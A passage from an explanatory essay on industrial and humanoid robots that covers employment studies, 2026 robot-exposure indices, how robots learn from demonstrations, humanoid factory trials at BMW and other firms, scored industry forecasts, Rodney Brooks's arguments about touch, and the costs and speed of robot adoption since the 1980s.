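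Carmakers had 38 percent of the robots, and the effects were largest around Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw in Michigan. This makes the estimate somewhat vulnerable, because anything else that hurt car towns in those years could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked other possible causes, including trade, and found that they did not explain the result.

Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found the opposite for Japan in *Robots and Employment: Evidence from Japan, 1978–2017*. In their data, the prices of robots for different jobs fell at different rates. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, for example, the car industry gained more than the electrical industry because it did more welding. They estimated that a 1 percent fall in robot prices led an industry to use about 1.5 percent more robots and employ 0.44 percent more people.

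Both results can be right. Suppose robots let a car company make each car with 10 percent less labor, and it lowers its prices. If it then sells 20 percent more cars, it needs 8 percent more workers (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If it sells only 5 percent more, it needs 5.5 percent fewer. Japanese carmakers and electronics firms were expanding their exports for much of the period, so their sales were more likely to grow enough to add jobs. American carmakers were losing customers, some of them to Japanese carmakers.

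The studies also measured different things. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito measured what happened when robots got cheaper, which lowers a firm's costs and encourages it to grow, while Acemoglu and Restrepo measured what happened in places whose industries were adopting robots, whatever the reason. A forecaster couldn't use either result to predict what robots will do to employment in another country without some idea of how much more its factories could sell.

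### Robot exposure in 2026

Two groups published new scores for robots in the autumn of 2026. One of them, the AI company Anthropic, rated whether existing robots can do each physical task in O\*NET. According to its report *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34 percent of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Anthropic also found that wages and employment fell more over the past 50 years in jobs that were more exposed to robots. Many of those jobs were in factories that also faced foreign competition, so robots may not have caused all of the difference.

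Welding illustrates the gap between feasibility and cost. Robots with cameras and AI can weld, but automating the work around the weld, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a human welder, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index.

In October 2026, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, published an index of what robots might do if current research succeeds. They used an AI model to extract robot capabilities from 78 documents and reduced them to 16, in eight groups. To see which mattered most, they removed each group in turn and measured how far the average occupation moved in the ranking:

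| Group | Capabilities | Average movement, in percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Grasping; dexterous movement within the hand; using tools; handling soft or unpredictable objects | 11.6 |
| Locomotion | Moving over ground; moving through air or water | 3.8 |
| Interaction with people | Communicating; physically helping and working with people | 2.9 |
| Navigation | Mapping and finding its own position; planning a path | 2.1 |
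| Maintenance and autonomy | Monitoring and repairing itself; working independently | 2.0 |
| Cognition | Reasoning about tasks | 1.5 |
| Perception | Vision; touch and force | 1.3 |
| Teamwork among robots | Coordinating as a group | 0.6 |

Manipulation leads partly because the group includes four capabilities. When Sartor and colleagues weighted each group equally, locomotion mattered almost as much. Among single capabilities, physically helping people had the largest effect, at 2.5 points, followed by moving over ground, grasping, and reasoning about tasks.

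To calculate the scores, Sartor and colleagues had a language model rate from 0 to 4 how closely each of the 16 capabilities relates to each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET. The model rated every pair 20 times, answering as four kinds of expert. They averaged each pair's ratings, divided the average by 4, and added up the 16 results for each ability. Manual dexterity scored 7.00 out of a possible 16, and written comprehension scored 1.06.

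An occupation's score is the average of the scores for its abilities, weighted by how important each ability is to the job and how much of it the job needs. If a job used only those two abilities, and dexterity had four times the weight of reading, its score would be (4 × 7.00 + 1 × 1.06) ÷ 5 = 5.81. Sartor and colleagues then converted the scores to show how far each occupation is above or below the average.

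Touch and force sensing had the smallest effect of the 16 capabilities, moving the average occupation's score by only 0.4 points, which is odd given how much assembly depends on touch. One likely reason is that O\*NET's list of abilities includes several kinds of sight and hearing but no sense of touch. The index also measures how much work a capability is relevant to, rather than how many jobs can't be automated without it.

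Welders, machinists and assemblers are all outside the top 20 and the bottom 20 of the 774 occupations. Production workers, a group that includes all three trades, average 0.98 standard deviations above the mean. They rank fourth among 22 groups, behind construction, farming and transportation, but near the bottom in rankings of exposure to language models.

Sartor and colleagues describe the scores as an upper bound because they don't account for cost or what robots can do today. For example, sewing machine operators rank second and people who sew by hand rank third, even though cloth bends and stretches as much as anything on a car assembly line. A much simpler index, which only measures how much a job depends on physical abilities, ranks the 774 occupations in almost the same order.

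## Humanoid and general-purpose robots

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Companies that make humanoids want one machine to do many kinds of manual work in places built for people. A factory could then give the robot a job without building new fixtures or rearranging the line, which would remove much of the integration cost of earlier robots. By late 2026 humanoids were working in a few car plants and warehouses, most of them in trials, and they mostly moved parts from one place to another.

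### How robots learn from examples

Instead of replaying stored positions, many newer robots, humanoid or not, use a neural network that engineers have trained on examples.

The usual training examples are demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot remotely by moving a copy of its arms or wearing a virtual-reality headset. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method, in which the operator records a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. For example, 300 recordings of 20 seconds give 100 minutes of examples. The computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Training then adjusts the network until the commands it predicts from the images and positions are close to the operator's.

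With this method, engineers no longer have to specify the task in complete detail, as they did in 1981. No engineer could write a rule for every way a towel can crumple, but a network can learn to fold towels from examples.

Small errors can build up, though. Suppose a task takes 200 movements, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the robot in a position that none of the demonstrations covered. This will happen at least once in about 18 percent of attempts (1 − 0.999^200), and the network may not have learned how to get back. Developers therefore often also record demonstrations of recovering from mistakes.

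Developers use vision-language-action models to cover many tasks with one network. They start with a model trained on web data to connect pictures with text, then train it further on robot demonstrations labeled with instructions. The model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink", and produces arm movements. The web data help it recognize kinds of plates that were not in the demonstrations.

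Robots can also learn by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. A computer scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring movements more likely. In a simulator, thousands of virtual robots can practice at once without breaking anything. This has worked well for walking but is harder for fitting parts or folding cloth, because a small error in the simulated friction or stiffness can produce movements that fail on the real object. Practice on a real robot avoids that problem but is slow, wears out the machine, and requires a way to reset the task after each attempt.

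The main shortage is training data. Language models could learn from text already on the web, but hardly any recordings of robot movements existed. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training and the model's performance. It attributes this largely to the cost of collecting physical data and the limits of simulation. It also notes that hands with many joints need better sensing and better demonstrations than two-fingered grippers do, which makes the most humanlike hands the hardest to train.

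### Tests in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence published one of the more thorough tests of a vision-language-action model. The model, π0.5, controlled a robot with two arms, simple grippers and a wheeled base. The company trained it on about 400 hours of demonstrations with such robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other kinds of robot and from the web. When someone asks the robot to clean a kitchen, the model first chooses a step, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movements for the next second or so.

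The researchers tested the robot in homes that had contributed no training data, where it put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. They also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well on these tasks as one trained on data from the test homes.

The robot still made mistakes. The researchers gave partial credit, so a robot that put three of four dishes in the sink scored well, but a car plant would count a car missing a wheel as a failure.

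In November 2025 the company published a successor, π\*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts and from corrections people made while it worked. Its tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. That is fast progress, but a robot that fails 10 percent of the time would need nearly seven such halvings to fail once in a thousand attempts.

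### Loading sheet metal at BMW

The best-documented factory trial of a humanoid took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot was the Figure 02, from the Californian start-up Figure. People in the plant's body shop take sheet-metal parts from racks and place them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots weld them. The humanoid took over this loading job. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives these totals:

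- more than 1,250 hours of running time
- more than 90,000 parts loaded
- more than 30,000 cars that used those parts

BMW confirmed the totals in a press release by Torka, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, which describes the work as a pilot. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about 25 working weeks if one robot ran at a time. Neither company says how many robots took part.

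The robot had to place each part within 5 mm of the right position. Figure also set these targets:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Whole cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading |
| Cycles with all three parts loaded correctly | More than 99% per shift |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | None per shift |

Figure did not publish how close the robot came to any of these targets, but its totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which over 1,250 hours averages one cycle every 150 seconds. The robot could still have met the 84-second target, because it may have spent much of the time waiting for the next car.

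The accuracy target was also less strict than it looks. A ten-hour shift has 240 cycles at 150 seconds each, so a 99 percent success rate would allow two or three bad loads per shift. If a person had to correct them, the robot would miss its target of no interventions.

The forearm broke down more often than any other part of the robot. It has to fit three joints, their motors and their wiring into a small space without overheating. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

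BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its employees were used to new machines. The trial therefore showed that a humanoid could do one of the few manual jobs left in the most automated part of a car plant. The task still depended on a fixture that held the parts for welding.

In June 2026 the BMW Group announced a harder job for the Figure 03, in logistics. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. According to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, the containers don't always arrive in the same position, and parts may shift on the way. The robot can work for four to five hours before a second robot takes over while it charges. BMW calls this a test and has given no target for the number of robots. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are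 Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that BMW's head of logistics at the plant said the robots were "still slower than humans".

### Paid work, pilots and plans

Most other reports of humanoids in factories and warehouses also concern tests or future plans:

| Robot and user | Task | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 at BMW, Spartanburg | Sorting parts onto trolleys | Test |
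| AEON at BMW, Leipzig | Battery assembly and making components | Pilot planned from summer 2026 |
| Apollo at Mercedes | Sorting and handling components | Test |
| Apollo at GXO warehouses | Warehouse work | Up to 1,000 robots over four years, if trials succeed |
| Boston Dynamics robots at Hyundai | Arranging parts for assembly workers | Plan |
| Digit at its maker's main customer | Moving materials | Three robots, confirmed by the customer |
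| Optimus at Tesla | Practice, then general factory work | Production just starting |

The clearest figures on paid work come from Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, because it went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362, none of it from robot sales. That would pay eight or nine warehouse workers for six months at $40,000 a year each.

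Agility also had commitments for nine sites and a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027. That is $300,000 per robot, although the price may include services. The buyer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated buyer would be.

GXO's plan to use Apptronik's Apollo robots is also conditional. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them. Apptronik would therefore bear some of the risk that the robots are slow or unreliable.

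Chinese companies have built more humanoids, but their announcements mostly give production figures, which don't show how many robots are doing factory work. AgiBot made its 15,000th robot in June 2026 (Jungco, *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone*, 2026). In September, UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou that can make more than 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, some with legs and some on wheels (Le Fil Robotique, *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes*, 2026).

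Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Nexithon Technologies quotes him as saying that most of the others were for entertainment. His estimate is rough, but someone in the industry has little reason to understate the number of working robots. By comparison, factories have about five million robots of all kinds, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

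Some carmakers doubt that they need robots with a human shape. Carscoops quotes GM's product chief as saying that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". Wheels work well on flat factory floors, and BMW's AEON robot already has them. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told the *New York Times* that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs.

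### Company forecasts

Tesla has made some of the boldest forecasts for humanoid robots, and several of the forecast dates have passed. In July 2024 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own factories in 2025, and that he hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. In March 2025 he said he hoped Tesla would build about 5,000 of the robots that year.

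Tesla announced the start of Optimus production in October 2026, at its plant in Fremont, California. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the company said these were its first humanoids built to production standards, but published no figures for output, orders or sales. Musk now expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he blamed the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI.

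| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2024 | Useful Optimus robots in low production in 2025 | Wrong; production started in 2026 |
| Musk, July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | Wrong; no deliveries yet |
| Musk, March 2025 | About 5,000 Optimus robots built in 2025 | Almost certainly wrong |
| AgiBot executives, July 2026 | Large-scale commercial use in 2026 | Doubtful |
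| Musk, late 2026 | Useful Optimus robots at scale in late 2027 | Open |
| Figure, 2026 | 100,000 robots a year within four years | Open |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | More than 250,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 | Open |
| A humanoid maker's chief executive, 2025 | Robots in 10% of US households by 2030 | Open |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | About a billion humanoids in use by 2050 | Open |

AgiBot's forecast, reported in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), is hard to score because the company's executives did not define "large-scale". A few thousand working robots would be a lot for a new product but very few for manufacturing.

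Musk's latest forecast has a similar problem. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that Musk repeated it in December without saying how many robots he meant. He did give a number in October, when he said that making 20,000 robots a week would take at least another year. That is about a million a year, the planned capacity of the Fremont line. 易 adds that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can hold up the line.

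The forecasts for 2030 require very fast growth. If the world installed 20,000 humanoids in 2025, shipments would have to grow by 66 percent a year to reach Goldman Sachs's forecast of 250,000. That is nearly twice the growth rate that Joseph Engelberger wrongly expected for American robots in the 1980s. Goldman Sachs also expected nearly all the humanoids of 2030 to do industrial work, but in 2025 most were for entertainment.

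*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites the household forecast as an example of hype. The forecast would require about 13 million robots, even if every humanoid went to an American home. To reach that number from 20,000 in 2025, the total would have to grow about 3.7-fold every year for five years, almost as fast as Foxconn's would have needed to grow to reach a million robots.

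Not all company leaders share this optimism. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which several founders said humanoids were overhyped. Agility's technology chief said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Agility's accounts for the following six months are consistent with his statement.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

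Brooks is the best-known skeptic about humanoids, though he has spent decades building them. He started a humanoid project at MIT in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He also co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

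On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about technology, and he has scored it every year since. In Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he brought the scores up to mid-2026. The main ones about robots are:

| Prediction | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Right |
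| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | Right; still no plausible demonstration, he says |
| Such delivery robots in use | Not before 2028 | He counts it as right already |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | He counts it as right already |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Open |

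The record is good, but most of these predictions favor a pessimist, because a prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is right whether it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was less than 8.5 percent, so he was right, but anyone who had used 2027 as an estimate of when they would reach 30 percent would have been badly wrong. He says he was too optimistic about several technologies.

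The predictions that give a latest date are more informative, because they can be wrong if the event comes too early or too late. In the table, only the prediction about dexterous hands gives one. He also scores his own predictions, so he has to judge what counts. For example, the π0.5 robot worked in unfamiliar homes in 2025, but it moved on wheels. His prediction was about a robot that could also handle steps and clutter, so the test does not clearly contradict him.

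Early in 2025 Brooks added a new prediction, that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This will be hard to score, since he also thinks dexterity may improve markedly by then. His September 2025 essay makes a more testable prediction, that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. A company could prove him wrong by making money from such robots before September 2035.

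Even that may lead to arguments about definitions. Brooks also expects people to keep calling robots "humanoid" when they have wheels, any number of arms, and grippers or suction cups in place of hands. If a company profits from wheeled robots with two-fingered grippers, either side could cite it as evidence. A scorer would need to decide in advance whether such a robot counts.

Brooks expects a long wait partly for historical reasons. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, with deployment coming after that. This may be a good rule for robot hands, which have improved little in factories in 40 years. It is less clear that the rule applies when a new learning method can use existing hands and arms.

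He also predicts that full-size walking robots will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless their mechanical design changes. Today's humanoids use powerful motors to keep their balance, and their legs can swing hard when they fall. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so it falls with at least eight times the energy. The usual emergency stop, which cuts the power, can itself make the robot fall over.

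A commenter on the essay, who wrote as if they worked at Agility, replied that factories could keep humanoids in a separate area, as they already do with other robots. The commenter thought a robot safe enough to leave that area was about 24 months away, in the autumn of 2027. Until then, separation weakens the case for humanoids, because a robot that needs a fenced-off space is not a direct replacement for a worker.

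### The missing sense of touch

In the same essay, Brooks argues that humanoid makers are training their robots on the wrong data. In 2025 Tesla was switching from remote-control demonstrations to video from workers who wore five cameras, and Figure planned to use video of people doing everyday tasks. This video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses or whether an object is slipping.

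He first argues that people had already found good ways to prepare the data for speech recognition, image recognition and language models, which engineers often cite as cases where a network learned everything from raw data. Speech software usually cuts a recording into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and measures the frequencies in each. The technique comes from the telephone industry, which had to find out how much of a sound it could leave out before listeners stopped understanding it. Image software keeps neighboring pixels together and looks for the same patterns all over the picture. Language models receive text already split into words and parts of words.

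People have not developed comparable ways to record touch, transmit it and play it back. Engineers therefore don't know which parts of a touch signal matter, and a network that learns only from video gets no touch data.

Brooks then cites evidence that people depend on touch. The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numb, she fumbled, dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

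This experiment supports him less than it seems. The woman had learned to light matches with full feeling in her fingers and had only just lost that feeling, while a robot could learn from the start with whatever sensors it has. She also succeeded in the end. The experiment is therefore better evidence that touch makes people fast and reliable than that the task is impossible without it. Factories do need speed and reliability, though.

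Brooks also thinks that even a robot with good touch sensors may need to learn both a plan and how to adjust it by touch. In most robot learning, the robot learns a rule for choosing its next action from what its sensors currently detect. People seem instead to follow a plan, such as finding the edge of the connector, turning the connector and then pushing it, and use touch to adjust each step.

### The case for more data

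Researchers who expect more data and larger models to be enough often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge, for example in chess, speech and vision. By this argument, engineers who study how human touch works may be repeating an old mistake. Brooks replies that those successes also used human knowledge, in how people prepared the data.

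One of his readers pointed out that skeptics used to say a language model could not master language from text alone, because it had no experience of the things words refer to. They were wrong, and people who say that video is not enough for dexterity could be wrong in the same way. But the reader also noted that the web provided enormous amounts of text, and no comparable source of data exists for dexterity.

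Some companies are trying to create that data. The start-up Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, several hundred times as much as the household demonstrations for π0.5. The model's errors in predicting movements fell in a regular pattern as the data grew. If other groups find the same, robot learning may have the scaling law that Song and colleagues found missing. The result is encouraging but doesn't settle the dispute, because a lower prediction error doesn't show how often a robot can plug in a cable correctly.

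Another reader suggested that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, such as infrared, ultrasound or motion sensors. Brooks answered that he didn't object to any of these and was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. His claim is therefore much narrower than his essay's title. A humanoid that learned dexterity from cameras and force sensors together would be consistent with his argument about data, though it would contradict his ten-year forecast if it became profitable within that period.

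A third reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her way of handling things would be too slow or limited for factory work. He gave the example of reaching into a bag and finding the right object without looking. But when someone else asked whether a slow robot could be useful if it worked around the clock, he said speed was not his point, and that robots trained in the current way would not learn the tasks at all. His first answer is easier to defend, since many tasks allow a robot to see what it is doing.

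### Evidence from 2026

Humanoid makers have moved some way toward Brooks's position. The BMW Group says the Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms. The cameras may help because a hand often blocks the view from the robot's head. Neither BMW nor Figure has published a comparison of the robot's success rate with the touch sensors on and off, which would be a useful test.

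Tesla no longer relies only on video either. According to 易, it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots to practice tasks repeatedly, and to combine this practice with demonstrations, video and reinforcement learning. If 10,000 robots each practiced for eight hours a day, they would produce 80,000 hours of data daily. The robots could also record the forces in their joints and fingers, which no video of a person contains. The plan supports both Sutton's emphasis on large amounts of data and Brooks's claim that video alone is the wrong kind of data.

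Results on real tasks are mixed. Sorting parts onto a trolley, as at BMW, mostly needs vision and a firm grip, so success there would be weak evidence about touch. Plugging in cables is a better test of touch, and the robots that NVIDIA and Foxconn tried in 2026 still failed at it too often for regular production. Handling soft materials is another good test. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu that work in Chinese garment factories. To separate two pieces of fabric, a robot has to press hard enough to grip the cloth but gently enough not to pull it out of shape. A published error rate for that job over several months would be more relevant to the dispute than videos.

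Better data alone may not be enough, because robot hands are still unreliable. Tesla's managers said in October that they had mostly settled Optimus's mechanical design except for the hands, the hardest part, which still had problems with their custom gears, structure and long-term durability. Brooks had written a year earlier that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

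## Installation costs and the speed of adoption

Many tasks stayed manual because no machine could do them well enough. Where a robot could do the work, a firm still had to decide whether installing one would be profitable, and the robot itself usually accounted for less than half of the total cost.

### What an installation cost in 1982

William Tanner and William Adolfson, two consultants, estimated the cost of putting robots into car plants for the US Department of Transportation. Hunt and Hunt reproduced their figures for one robot that loads parts into a machine and for a line of 12 robots that weld car bodies. Grouped under broader headings, they are:

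| | One machine-loading robot | Line of 12 welding robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | $55,000 | $850,000 |
| System design | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Tooling, conveyors and fixtures | $20,000 | $550,000 |
| Controls and safety equipment | $12,000 | $250,000 |
| Preparing the site and moving equipment | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Assembly, installation, programming and debugging | $5,000 | $350,000 |
| Training | $3,000 | $25,000 |
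| Lost output during start-up | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $125,000 | $2,500,000 |

Robots made up 44 percent of the cost of the single installation and 34 percent of the cost of the 12-robot line. The line cost more per robot, at about $208,000, partly because its robots had to coordinate with one another as well as with the conveyor.

Other estimates were higher. Hogge and Cutchin (1983), in *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, a report for the US International Trade Commission, put the cost of installation at 175 to 500 percent of the robot's price. They also found that more than 90 percent of the robots going into American factories had to work with equipment 10 to 20 years old, so engineers had to connect them to machines not designed for them.

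In the Michigan Delphi survey, firms that used robots said an installation had to pay for itself in two to three years. With a payback period of 2.5 years, the $125,000 installation has to save $50,000 a year. Halving the price of the robot cuts the total cost by only 22 percent, to $97,500, so the installation still has to save $39,000 a year. On the welding line, halving the price of the robots cuts the total cost by 17 percent.

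### Shifts, wages and the return a firm demands

A robot's savings depend heavily on how many hours a day it works. Suppose the machine-loading robot replaces one worker on each shift. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987) gives the average wage of American manufacturing workers in 1984 as $9.19 an hour, or $18,380 for a year of 2,000 hours. Tanner and Adolfson assumed one maintenance worker for every ten robots on each shift, so if that worker earns the same wage, maintenance uses up about a tenth of the savings.

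| Shifts a day | Yearly saving at $9.19 an hour | Payback period | Payback period if labor costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,500 | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 | $33,100 | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 | $49,600 | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

A small shop that paid average wages and worked one shift would have waited more than seven years to recover the cost of a robot, while a car plant with two shifts and expensive labor could have recovered it in about two years with the same robot doing the same job. The figures in the table are also calculated for a robot that always has work, but a shop that makes small batches loses part of each shift to reprogramming, as in the welding example.

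Delays at the start lengthen the payback period too. Users warned Hunt and Hunt to expect a longer start-up than planned. If the robot saves nothing for its first six months, a payback period of 2.5 years becomes 3 years, even if the firm loses no output in the meantime.

Interest rates matter because a firm must either borrow the money or give up what it could have earned elsewhere. The table below shows how much the $125,000 installation has to save each year for ten years to earn various rates of return:

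| Return on the investment | Saving needed each year |
|---|---|
| 5% | $16,200 |
| 15% | $24,900 |
| 20% | $29,800 |
| 30% | $40,400 |

American banks charged their best customers about 15 percent interest in 1982, which made robots much harder to justify than they would have been at 5 percent. Many firms also demanded returns far above the cost of borrowing. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed American and Japanese firms and found that the American firms often required a return of at least 30 percent from a robot, while the Japanese firms often accepted 20 percent. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, estimated that the Japanese firms would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied the American standard.

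A short payback period is stricter still. If a robot lasts ten years, a firm that wants its money back in 2.5 years is demanding a return of about 38 percent a year. The firm will turn down many robots that would have been profitable, so a forecaster who assumes that firms buy whatever is profitable will predict adoption too early.

### Robot prices today

North American companies ordered 36,766 robots in 2025 for $2.25 billion, or about $61,000 each, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026). I-Connect007 (2026) reported orders for the first quarter of 2026 that average about $60,000 per robot. American consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982, so after inflation the average robot now costs about a third as much as the one in Tanner and Adolfson's example, though it may be smaller.

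Collaborative robots are cheaper. Companies ordered 7,212 of them in 2025 for $241 million, as The Robot Report (2026) noted, or about $33,000 each.

These figures leave out most of the integration cost. By a common industry rule of thumb, a complete installation costs two to three times as much as the robot, or roughly $120,000 to $180,000 for an average robot. The robot would then account for a third to a half of the total, much as it did in 1982, which suggests that integration has become cheaper at about the same rate as robots. The rule is rough, and Hogge and Cutchin's range shows how far individual projects can depart from it.

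According to Müller, installing a robot also takes a wide range of engineering knowledge, for example in machine vision and process design, which small and medium-sized firms often lack. They can hire a system integrator, a company that designs and installs robot systems, but Müller writes that the supply of integrators is often the bottleneck. Lower robot prices don't relieve that shortage, and may worsen it by attracting more customers.

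### Robot prices relative to wages

In *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, Tani (1987) tried to forecast the adoption of robots from their cost. Tani used data for 1980 to 1985, when the average price of an advanced robot in Japan fell from 12.6 million yen to 7.7 million. The price fell by about 10 percent each time the total number of robots ever made doubled. Tani also used a survey figure that put the full cost of a system at 2.07 times the price of the robot.

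In these data, a 10 percent fall in the price of robots relative to wages was associated with about 45 percent more robots per worker. Such a strong response is possible if robots are almost cheap enough to use for many tasks. But Tani had only six yearly observations, and robots became cheaper and more common each year, so the same figures would appear if firms had been copying one another rather than responding to prices.

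The American record suggests that Tani's estimate was too high, at least for other countries. According to the president of GMF Robotics, robots in the United States cost at most half as much in 1991 as in 1982. Tani's relationship would then predict about 12 times as many robots per worker, even if wages had not risen. The country actually had about five times as many, with a manufacturing workforce of roughly the same size.

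The forecast was also sensitive to wages. Tani's model projected 117,500 advanced robots in Japanese manufacturing in 1995 if Japanese wages did not grow, and 1,184,000 if they grew by 4 percent a year. In the model, higher wages increased demand for robots, and the resulting growth in production lowered prices, which increased demand further. Japan has never come close to the higher figure, and had about 450,000 robots in 2024.

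### How long adoption took

The time from first use to wide use depends greatly on what counts as wide use:

| Technology | Starting point | Later point | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical control, US | First use in each industry | Half of the major potential users had begun using it | About 5 | Mansfield |
| Numerical control, US | On sale in the mid-1950s | 3 to 4 percent of metal-cutting machine tools | About 25 | Hunt and Hunt |
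| Spot-welding robots, US | GM's line at Lordstown, 1969 | Wide acceptance in industry | 10 | National Bureau of Standards workshop |
| Spot-welding robots, US | GM's line at Lordstown, 1969 | Average body shop 94 percent automated, by all kinds of machine | 20 | Jürgens |
| Robots of all kinds, US | First use in each industry | Half of the major potential users had begun using them | About 12 | Mansfield |
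| Robots of all kinds, Japan | First use in each industry | Half of the major potential users had begun using them | About 8 | Mansfield |

The first two rows can both be true because one counts firms and the other counts machine tools. Mansfield counted a firm as a user once it had begun using the technology. An aircraft maker with 500 machine tools would have counted once one of them had numerical control, even if the other 499 did not. Mansfield also looked only at major firms, while the count of machine tools includes those in thousands of small shops.

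Adoption happens in two stages, at different speeds. Large firms may try a machine within a few years of its first use in their industry, then take decades to install it everywhere it would be profitable. The share of surveyed firms that use a technology will therefore be high long before most of the work has changed.

American firms took up numerical control (NC) faster than robots, and Mansfield did not settle why. One likely reason is that an NC machine could take the place of an ordinary machine tool and do a similar job, while a robot often required new fixtures, conveyors and safety fences around it. Hunt and Hunt also cite research showing that new production equipment generally spreads more slowly than new products do. A factory has to fit a new machine into a process that is already running, which is harder than plugging in a new television at home.

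Adoption speed varied even more between industries than between technologies. In Mansfield's sample, it took 15 years after the first major American carmaker began using robots for half of them to do so. Reaching half took 17 years in electrical equipment and 3 in steel. In Japan, it took 6 years among carmakers and 2 in electrical equipment.

Mansfield explained the averages with a model he had published in 1961, in which firms copy earlier users and adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Adoption is faster when the machine is more profitable and slower when it requires a larger investment. According to this model, Japanese firms imitated faster entirely because they started later. American carmakers began with the robots of the early 1960s and had nobody to learn from, while Japanese firms could study American experience and buy better machines.

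### Which firms use robots

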